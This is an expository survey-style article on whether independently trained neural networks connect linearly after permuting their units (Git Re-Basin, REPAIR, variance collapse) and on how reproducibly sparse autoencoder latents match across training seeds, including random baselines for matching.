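In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that barriers between sufficiently wide, independently trained networks come only from differences in unit order. If they are right, the loss has essentially one low region, or basin, with a vast number of copies because the units can come in any order.

Jordan and colleagues quote the formal version of the conjecture, that training ends with high probability in a set where each network $\theta_1$ has a single permutation that removes the barrier between it and every other network $\theta_2$ in the set. According to Sharma and colleagues, researchers often misquote the conjecture as the weaker claim that each pair of networks has its own permutation.

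The first evidence came from small networks. Entezari's group looked for permutations with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. The search took days. It brought the barrier close to zero for wide networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the barrier rose sharply with depth. They also found that barriers between independently trained networks look much like barriers between a network and random reorderings of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this fits the opposite conclusion equally well, because both comparisons would still show barriers if trained networks lay in many different basins that no permutation could bring together.

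They also constructed two networks that no permutation can connect. The task is to recognise points with $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$ in the square $[-1,1]^2$. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and both compute $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$, which is zero for these points and negative for the others. Network A tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, while network B tests them in the opposite order.

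With the units in their original order, the first-layer weights of A and B average to zero, so the midpoint network gives the same output for every input. With B's first-layer units swapped, the midpoint's first layer depends only on $x_2-x_1$. This difference is 0.8 both for (−0.4, 0.4), which belongs to the class, and for (0.1, 0.9), which does not. Reordering the second layer cannot make the midpoint network distinguish these points. The example does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only networks found by training, because Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights by hand.

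### Git Re-Basin's results

The results were much better on trained networks. All three of Ainsworth and colleagues' methods removed the barrier between plain networks with three hidden layers of 512 units trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they found no barrier between two ResNet20 networks after making them up to 32 times as wide as usual. They describe this as the first such result for independently trained ResNets. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, weight matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

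| Method | What it uses | Barrier | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Activations on training data | Zero on MNIST, close to weight matching elsewhere | Up to one pass over the training data, then one assignment problem per layer |
| Weight matching | Weights only | Zero on MNIST and for very wide ResNet20s | 3 seconds for the MNIST networks, 194 seconds for the widest ResNet20 |
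| Straight-through estimator | Weights and the training loss | Lowest, by a small margin | A whole training run, with weight matching at every step |

Weight matching is the most surprising of the three methods because it performs nearly as well as the others without using any data. The straight-through estimator does more computation but gains little from it, which suggests that weight matching already achieves most of the improvement possible through permutation in these cases. However, both methods could be missing the same better solution.

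After alignment, the image classifiers ResNet20 and VGG-16 still had clear barriers at their standard widths, but the barriers shrank as the networks became wider. The methods also failed for VGG networks on MNIST and for plain MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate.

Early in training, a loss barrier remained between aligned networks, and it disappeared only gradually as training went on. Sharma and colleagues later found that a single permutation can align two networks at every stage of training. They also found that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training. Weight matching therefore fails early at least partly because it doesn't find suitable permutations that exist.

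A barrier that remains after alignment does not prove that no good permutation exists, because the search may have missed one. Trying every permutation is possible with two units per layer, as in the hand-built example, but not with 512. After a single pass of weight matching, the averaged ResNet50 performed so badly that anyone who stopped there might have concluded that the two networks had little in common.

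### Variance collapse

Averaging can also leave a barrier even when the units are paired well. Jordan and colleagues traced much of the barrier in deep networks to the averaging itself.

Consider a matched pair of units in the first layer, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be their pre-activations on the same inputs. The midpoint network's unit computes exactly $(X_1+X_2)/2$. If both units have variance $V$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the averaged unit is

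$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,V .$$

Averaging two units keeps the full variance only if their correlation $\rho$ is 1. Matched units typically have a correlation of 0.4, which leaves the averaged unit with 70% of the original variance because the differing parts of the two responses partly cancel. Averaging unrelated units leaves 50%, so matching reduces the loss of variance from 50% to 30%.

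The calculation is exact only for the first layer. If every layer kept 70% of the variance it received, about 3% would remain after ten layers. The measured variance fell almost to zero by the last layer of a plain 35-layer network, and by a factor of more than ten in VGG networks and ResNet50. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse. When units' activations barely change from one input to the next, the output layer has little information to distinguish the inputs.

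### REPAIR

REPAIR, a correction introduced by Jordan and colleagues, rescales and shifts each unit of the averaged network. At the midpoint between the two original networks, it sets the unit's mean and standard deviation to the averages of their values in those networks. If two matched first-layer units have equal variances and a correlation of 0.4, the scaling factor is $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2.

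One version calculates all the factors from the two original networks, which is only approximate beyond the first layer. It let averaged MNIST networks exceed 90% accuracy with up to 27 layers, compared with 6 before, but it was not enough for ResNet50. The exact version runs about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network, measures each unit's mean and variance, and corrects them. Folding the corrections into the weights and biases then preserves the network's original architecture.

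| Aligned networks | Midpoint accuracy before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8 times as wide, BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20, 8 times as wide, LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, twice as wide, ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18s had an accuracy of 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so that barrier is almost gone, even at the standard width. On ImageNet, a gap of 20.1 percentage points remains for ResNet50 and 12.9 for the wider version. A ResNet20 whose last block has 1,024 channels has almost no barrier on CIFAR-10, so harder data seem to require wider networks.

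Ainsworth and colleagues succeeded on CIFAR-10 where others had failed because they replaced the usual batch normalisation (BatchNorm) with layer normalisation (LayerNorm), as the two ResNet20 rows show. LayerNorm rescales the activations separately for each input, which may stop the losses from building up. After training, BatchNorm uses stored statistics, which no longer fit the averaged network.

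For ImageNet, Ainsworth and colleagues kept BatchNorm but, at the suggestion of Jordan's group, recomputed its statistics after averaging. This is equivalent to applying REPAIR to the convolutional layers alone. Jordan and colleagues got 53.2% on ResNet50 this way, close to the 51% from weight matching.

The ResNet50 results therefore separate the two problems fairly cleanly. With aligned units but no correction, the midpoint network's accuracy is below 1%. With the correction but a poor one-pass alignment, it is 1.4%, barely higher than with no alignment. With the correction and a good alignment, it exceeds 50%. The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. REPAIR corrects only means and variances, so averaging may still cause some of the loss, but the search may also have missed better pairs, or some units may have no counterpart.

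This evidence for the conjecture is slightly indirect because, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, a network that REPAIR has corrected no longer lies on the straight line between the original networks.

Averaging is most useful when two networks have learned from different data. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 so that one network saw mostly the first 50 classes and the other mostly the last 50. Their best average had a test loss of 1.73, lower than either original. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary BatchNorm networks and REPAIR and got a test loss of 1.30. Averaging can also lower loss without improving accuracy. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks, test loss fell by 43%, but accuracy fell from about 98.6% to 98.3%.

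### Transformers and separately pretrained models

Permutations alone have not been enough to connect transformers linearly. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) credits the first linear connection between transformers to Theus and colleagues, who also had to rotate the residual stream. A conjecture about transformers would therefore probably have to allow for such rotations.

There is less evidence about language models. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 models separately and found a substantial barrier on the straight line between them. They did not align the models first, so the barrier is not evidence against the conjecture. They also found curved paths of low loss between the models, even those trained with different optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates).

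The choice of optimizer may still limit what matching can achieve. In Zhang and colleagues' models, weight matrices trained with the common optimizer AdamW have a few unusually large singular values, while those trained with the newer Muon have singular values in a narrower range. Reordering units doesn't change singular values, so no permutation could make an AdamW matrix equal to a Muon matrix. A low barrier doesn't require equal matrices, but the difference in singular values limits how far methods that align networks by the distance between their weights can reduce that distance.

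Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, fine-tuned two separately pretrained models for different tasks. They aligned the pretrained models and applied the same permutation to the fine-tuned versions. The merged VGG-16 still did much worse than one made from models with a common starting point, and its activations again had too little variance. Rescaling the activations separately for each task improved the results considerably. For a standard image transformer, the rescaling increased the number of parameters by only 0.4%.

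### A gain near the ends of the line

The barrier measures only the worst point on the line between two networks, so it can miss improvements elsewhere. Kiss and colleagues found a small but consistent improvement in accuracy near the ends of the line, which they named BUMP, for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak". They trained 100 ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths and aligned them in 50 pairs by weight matching. Moving a tenth of the way from each network towards its partner raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points at 16 times the standard width, 0.12 points at 8 times and 0.05 points at 4 times.

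Without alignment, the same step lowered accuracy slightly, and a step of the same length towards a random point made almost no difference. The gain therefore depends on the partner being both trained and aligned, but it does not seem to come from copying the partner's answers. The mixed network newly got about 60 test images right. On average, the partner's top prediction matched the mixed network's answer on 40.7 of these images, and an unrelated third network's top prediction matched it on 39.3.

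The finding has little bearing on the conjecture, which concerns the whole line, but it suggests that alignment can be useful even where the midpoint performs poorly. The practical gain is modest. The two original networks were about 95.0% accurate, and the best mixture of their weights was 95.2% accurate. Averaging their outputs gave 95.8%, but that requires running both networks.

### Networks that connect without alignment

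Some networks do not need matching. Two copies of a network that share the first part of their training and then train separately usually stay linearly connected, because their units took on their roles before the copies split. According to Sharma and colleagues, the shared part has to cover about 3% of training for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for ResNet50 on ImageNet. This is why people can often average models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model without matching their units.

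Freezing some weights at constants that differ between units can have a similar effect, even when the networks start from different random weights. Bürgin and colleagues' explanation is that training favours small weights, and the frozen weights let some units learn a given feature with smaller weights than other units would need. If these differences are large enough, the same unit learns the same feature in every run.

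In tests on MNIST, networks with large frozen weights averaged well without alignment, but networks whose frozen weights were all zero did not, even though the freezing had formally removed the permutation symmetry. On artificial data, averaging worked better when the data varied in more dimensions. The midpoint network's accuracy was 46.4 percentage points below that of the originals with 2 dimensions, 15.7 points below with 8, and 6.1 points below with 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

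Bürgin and colleagues also checked whether units at the same position matched. They compared the total correlation between those units with the total under the best permutation. The two totals became nearly equal as the frozen weights grew, so in this case a low barrier does go together with similar units.

Very wide networks can connect for the opposite reason. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks without aligning them or freezing any weights. The table gives the drop in accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points.

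| Network and data | Width multiplier | No alignment | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain network, FashionMNIST (clothing images) | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The table shows that matching is hardly necessary for these networks, since even random permutations left the accuracy of the averaged networks high. It doesn't establish that matching does harm, because the results vary a lot from pair to pair.

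This is because each network uses only a small share of its units, and the shares overlap less as the networks become wider. Suppose two networks have four hidden ReLU units each, but A uses only units 1 and 2 and B uses only units 3 and 4, with all other weights at zero. Averaging halves every incoming and outgoing weight, so each network's contribution to the output shrinks to a quarter. The midpoint network outputs $\tfrac14(f_A+f_B)$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the original outputs, so it ranks the classes exactly as the average of the two outputs would.

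The smaller outputs make the network less confident, which raises its loss. The loss barrier also came close to zero, but only after Ito and colleagues rescaled the outputs. In the widest networks, the midpoint's outputs then pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the two original networks' outputs.

The effect depends on strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The networks connected with a coefficient of 0.003, but VGG-11 and ResNet20 had large barriers again with 0.0001. Ainsworth and colleagues used 0.0005 for their CIFAR-10 networks, which may be one reason averaging without alignment failed for them.

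This is awkward support for the conjecture. If sufficiently wide networks connect whatever the order of their units, the formal version is trivially true, because the required permutation can leave every unit where it is. Width would then help partly by making room for both networks in the same layers, and not only by making good matches easier to find.

A low barrier therefore does not prove that paired units have the same function. In Ito and colleagues' widest networks, averaging works because the units at a given position are mostly unrelated. Results from the straight-through estimator need similar caution, since it selects permutations for the low loss of the average and not for the similarity of the units. A simple control is to average the networks under several random permutations. If those averages perform as well as the aligned one, the low barrier is no evidence for the pairing.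 If they perform much worse, the alignment reflects real structure in the layer as a whole, but checking any single pair still requires a separate test.

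## Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

Averaging two networks can work even when many of their units are poorly matched. Poor matches matter more when interpreting a model with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers study latents one at a time. Many of them hope that an SAE can list the features a language model uses, which might let them check, for example, that the model never lies. If such a list exists and SAEs recover it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same features, so nearly every latent in one should closely match a latent in the other.

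### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights.

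They then solved the assignment problem twice, once with the cosine similarities between encoder vectors and once with those between decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. This test is stricter than a threshold on decoder similarity alone.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The cosines of matched latents formed a high cluster and a low one, and where the two matchings disagreed, the cosines were usually low in both. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. Some latents may therefore be unique to their run, no matter how many other runs are compared.

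Larger dictionaries agreed less. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Most of the SAEs in the study were of the TopK type, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Raising $k$ lowered the agreement, and longer training raised it. SAEs that use ReLU with a penalty on activations agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

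Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, and the researchers scored how well it predicted which texts activate the latent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Latents that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10, responds to characters embedded in longer words. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that a person could understand.

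### Why larger dictionaries agree less

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of latents with a match between two SAEs trained from different seeds fell from 91.8% at 512 latents to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents per token. The number of matches rose from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856, so the larger dictionaries still contained more reproducible latents.

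Experiments on artificial data suggest why SAEs from different runs match imperfectly. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) built data from known features, so they could compare each SAE with the true features as well as with other SAEs. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, the true features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95 with their matched latents, but the latents of two runs had a mean of 0.77 with each other. Several latents can fit the same feature, and different runs learn different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because each SAE had too few latents to represent every feature.

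One dictionary can have both problems, with too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones. On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found that the rarest group of latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active group.

They use these results to argue that consistent features are attainable. After choosing the training settings that gave the best agreement, they reached a mean absolute decoder cosine of 0.80 between the matched latents of TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for SAEs twice as large, because the mean leaves out the encoders and high cosines offset low ones. About 17% of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58.

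Song and colleagues also cite a uniqueness theorem. If every input is an exact combination of at most $k$ dictionary vectors, and no two such combinations give the same result, then a suitable set of inputs determines the dictionary up to order and scale. For $m$ latents, the theorem uses a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ inputs, which is 940,800 even for a toy problem with $m=16$ and $k=3$. Their TopK SAE recovered the toy dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000 inputs, so fewer can be enough in practice. But real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem does not apply to them as stated.

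### When the encoder and decoder matchings agree

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem about when the two matchings coincide. They compare an SAE trained on $N$ activations with one trained on a fixed random fraction of them, and let $N$ grow. They assume that:

1. both runs have the same architecture and training objective;
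2. the average loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole population of activations;
3. training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss;
4. all SAEs with the lowest population loss have the same encoder and decoder vectors, apart from their order.

Under these assumptions, the best reordering brings the two sets of encoder vectors ever closer together, and does the same for the decoder vectors. If the best pairing in the limit also has a positive optimality gap for both encoders and decoders, the probability that both matchings choose the same permutation approaches 1. Two latents with identical decoder vectors would violate this condition.

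We cannot use the theorem to determine whether SAEs recover a model's own features, because its fourth assumption is that there is only one solution. But it does imply that if SAEs still differ after training on ample data, either training has not found the best solution or there is more than one.

Agreement between the matchings is also a much weaker condition than similarity. If a latent has a cosine of 0.3 with one candidate and nearly zero with all others, both matchings will probably choose that candidate. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on small amounts of data from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK, one of the types they used, is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token.

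| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Shared (both cosines above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, but the share of matching features was still rising quickly. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents have stopped changing.

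These percentages may overstate how much independent runs agree, because the SAEs being compared probably shared a starting seed. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would almost never happen by chance among 16,384 or more latents if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The numbers match in one of these pairs even though its average cosine is below 0.2.

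Two SAEs can have closely matched decoder vectors and still activate different latents on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can do this while reconstructing the data equally well. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, matched decoder vectors had a mean absolute cosine of 0.81, but the sets of latents active on the same input overlapped by only 40% (intersection over union).

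Splitting is one way this can happen. Suppose one SAE has a latent for dogs, and the other has two latents with that same decoder vector, each active on a different half of the texts about dogs. Both have a decoder cosine of 1 with the full latent, but if the activations are equally strong in both halves, their activation cosines with it are only $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. A one-to-one matching must still pair one of the two with an unrelated latent.

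In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) let a latent divide its weight among several partners. A latent's weight is its share of the SAE's activation energy, measured as mean squared activation. In one pair of SAEs, a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" gave 98.75% of its weight to a single partner, but this made up only 54.76% of the partner's weight. The partner covers almost all of the first latent's role but also does something else.

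### Matching across layers, and the shared seed

Researchers also match latents between layers of the same model to follow how features develop. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov did this for Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Because neighbouring layers share the residual stream, the weight vectors of their SAEs have roughly comparable coordinates. Matching by decoder vectors alone worked about as well as using both encoder and decoder vectors, but matching by encoder vectors alone worked poorly.

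A language model checked the pairs by comparing the written explanations of the matched latents. It judged that almost none of the pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, but the share rose after the tenth layer. Features from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed recognisable for about five layers. The researchers attribute the poor matches in the first layers mainly to differences in sparsity. For example, the SAE for layer 2 has an average of 141 active latents per token, while the one for layer 3 has 59. Choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved the results.

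They also used the matching to skip a layer of the model. They encoded the activations with one layer's SAE, reordered the latents, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. After the tenth layer, this raised the model's loss only slightly. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching worked at least as well, so the increase may be small mostly because the residual stream changes little from layer to layer.

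The shared seed is a more serious problem. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Latent 500, for example, therefore probably began with the same weights in every layer's SAE. Because neighbouring layers have similar activations, training could have led many latents with the same number to similar features. SAEs with different seeds might match less well.

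The seed cannot be the full explanation, because comparing latents by number, without matching, gave a high error. One could estimate the seed's influence by counting the matched pairs in which both latents have the same number. A random matching would contain one such pair on average for each pair of layers. Repeating the experiment with a different seed for each layer would be a more direct test.

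### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This rule ignores the encoder and allows latents to share a counterpart, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 42% on Pythia.

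They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The type of SAE makes a large difference. JumpReLU, in the table below, gives each latent its own learned threshold.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
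| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Longer training lowered the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Unstable latents were also less likely to have a match in the next layer, which suggests that a shared seed is not the only reason features persist across layers. Suvorikova and colleagues likewise found much of the disagreement among weak latents. In their six larger settings, the latents that together carried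 the last 10% of activation energy accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same subspace. Suppose one SAE has two latents with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has two with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both sets of vectors span the same plane, but the best pairing gives each matched pair a cosine of 0.6, so neither pair passes the threshold of 0.7.

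They showed that this can happen with artificial data. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

For GPT-2, the evidence is less direct. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for most of the unstable latents in the others. This test is lenient because the subspace is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the vectors use, is about 60% of the full dimension, and a random vector projected onto a subspace of that size would keep about 60% of its squared length.

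Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one SAE, which did almost as well on SAEs with other seeds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain every unstable latent.

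### Training SAEs to agree

Agreement also depends on the training method. In TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty raised the share of live latents that met the strict rule across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left far fewer latents alive, so the number of shared latents grew far less than the percentage suggests. In the SAE with 1,699 live latents, 35% is about 600, whereas 2% of the full dictionary is about 330. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

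Steering also improved. The test involved adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations and asking a language model whether the text had moved towards the latent's explained meaning. Among latents with a valid explanation, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. With the penalty, only 185 of the 300 sampled latents had a valid explanation.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in one step, which is fast but inaccurate. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimisation problem for every activation vector $h$:

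$$\min_{z\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert h-W_{\text{dec}}z-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

The last term keeps most entries of $z$ at zero but also makes the others too small, so the method refits the non-zero entries without that term. The method then updates the decoder, with a penalty on similar decoder vectors that are active together.

On artificial data with known features, ConSDL recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings. TopK SAEs also did so with 3,072 features, where their mean cosine was 0.98, but it fell to 0.18 with 12,288 features. On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's matched decoder vectors had a mean cosine of 0.84 across seeds, 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. ConSDL improved the correlation between matched activations more, by 13.3% over the best alternative.

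Duplicate latents can raise agreement without improving the features, because each duplicate has several near-identical candidates to match. Without the penalty on similar vectors, ConSDL reached a higher decoder cosine on the image model CLIP, 0.85 instead of 0.78, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates.

### Competing explanations

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation and to report their stability across seeds. On this view, even a better training procedure would find several equally good dictionaries.

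If the runs instead differ because training is imperfect, better optimisation should make them more similar. It does on artificial data, where Choi and colleagues found that methods with more agreement between seeds also came closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. But artificial data are designed to have a unique sparse dictionary, so this result cannot show that real activations have one.

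Results on real activations fit this explanation less well. Nelson and colleagues gave their SAEs an encoder with five steps instead of one. On artificial data with independent features, this made separate runs almost identical, with a mean cosine of 0.999. On Pythia 160M, the same change gave the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs they tested, but also the lowest agreement, at 0.80. They attribute the low agreement to remaining problems with optimisation. That is possible, but the result shows that lower error does not always come with more agreement.

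The feature-pool experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues also suggests that there is more than one good solution. They pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A reproducible dictionary can therefore be about as good as an irreproducible one, and the training objective does little to favor it. Further training even moved some of the latents towards directions that reappear less often.

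If the subspace is the right unit of comparison, groups of latents should agree better than single latents. Choi and colleagues found this pattern even for ConSDL. They grouped the latents of CLIP dictionaries by decoder direction and compared the groups' centres across seeds, on a scale where 1 is the agreement from repeating the grouping on a single dictionary. Groups of about 192 latents scored 1, and groups of about three scored 0.88. This is only modest support for comparing subspaces, because averaging makes larger groups easier to reproduce anyway. A shared subspace also cannot account for a rare feature that one SAE learns and another lacks the capacity to learn.

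The explanations probably hold for different latents. Frequent features reappear under most training methods, rare ones compete for a limited number of latents, and some of the rest are alternative descriptions of a common subspace. Nobody has a practical way to check whether a real SAE has reached the lowest possible loss, so it is not yet known how much of the disagreement better training would remove. Complete agreement would not prove that the features belong to the model either, because any procedure that always makes the same arbitrary choices would produce it, such as training twice with the same seed.

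## Telling real counterparts from forced pairs

The Hungarian method gives every unit a partner, even if the other network has nothing like it. It also picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, so matched units look more alike than units paired at random. A high average similarity therefore means little unless it is compared with the average that the same procedure gives for two unrelated sets of units.

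### Matching unrelated units

The cosine between two random vectors with 128 coordinates averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{128}\approx0.09$. But the best match for a vector among 512 random candidates usually has a cosine of about 0.27. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* used 32,768 candidates and 768 coordinates in its main experiment, and the best chance cosine at those sizes is about 0.15. The latent for Supreme Court citations had a cosine of only 0.10 with its assigned partner, so the match was no better than chance.

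Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 latents on 128-unit layers of networks that solve differential equations, then matched the decoder vectors of SAEs with different seeds. The matched pairs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.265 to 0.270. Matching two random dictionaries of the same size gave 0.255, so nearly all of the apparent similarity came from the matching itself.

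By contrast, a latent's activations had an average correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 with those of its best counterpart in another SAE. Patil and colleagues explain that the activity in these layers fills only a few effective dimensions, so many sets of directions can produce the same activations. However, they report no random baseline for these correlations. Each activation is a smooth function of position and time, so the best match among 512 may fit well by chance.

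A baseline has to go through the matching too. Shuffling the pairs after matching the real units drops the average similarity to about zero, which makes any matching look impressive by comparison. Reordering the second dictionary before matching doesn't help, because the algorithm finds the same pairs in any order. The baseline has to change the vectors or the activations.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
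|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Number of units and dimensions | Everything learned |
| SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the layer's covariance | The overall shape of the activations | Any structure beyond the covariance |
| SAEs trained on an untrained model | Architecture and input data | Everything the model learned |
| A random rotation of one layer | The geometry of the layer's responses | The directions of the individual units |

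When matching by activations, one can also give the second network the inputs in a different order and match again. Whole images or documents should stay together, as when splitting the inputs into halves. Patil and colleagues warn that shuffling single points of a smooth signal makes the test too easy to pass, and every physical quantity in their data passed it.

An untrained model is a useful control for SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 had few stable latents over a wide range of cosine thresholds, while SAEs trained on the pretrained GPT-2 had many. Automatic explanations could still score well on the random model, so a plausible explanation can't replace this check.

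The rotation is the strictest of these baselines for hidden units, because two layers can share a subspace without sharing any units. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) gradually rotated the activations of one image classifier and matched its units to another's at each step. The average correlation was highest with no rotation and fell steadily as the rotation grew. This held in early and late layers, and between networks with different seeds, architectures or training data. The units therefore match better than the shared geometry alone would explain. However, some of the drop could occur because rotation makes the skewed activations after a ReLU less skewed, and two variables with differently shaped distributions cannot correlate perfectly.

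### The spread of similarities

An average also hides how the similarities are distributed. A mean cosine of 0.55 could come from pairs that are all near 0.55, or from half the pairs at 0.95 and half at 0.15. In the second case, half the latents have close counterparts and the rest may have none.

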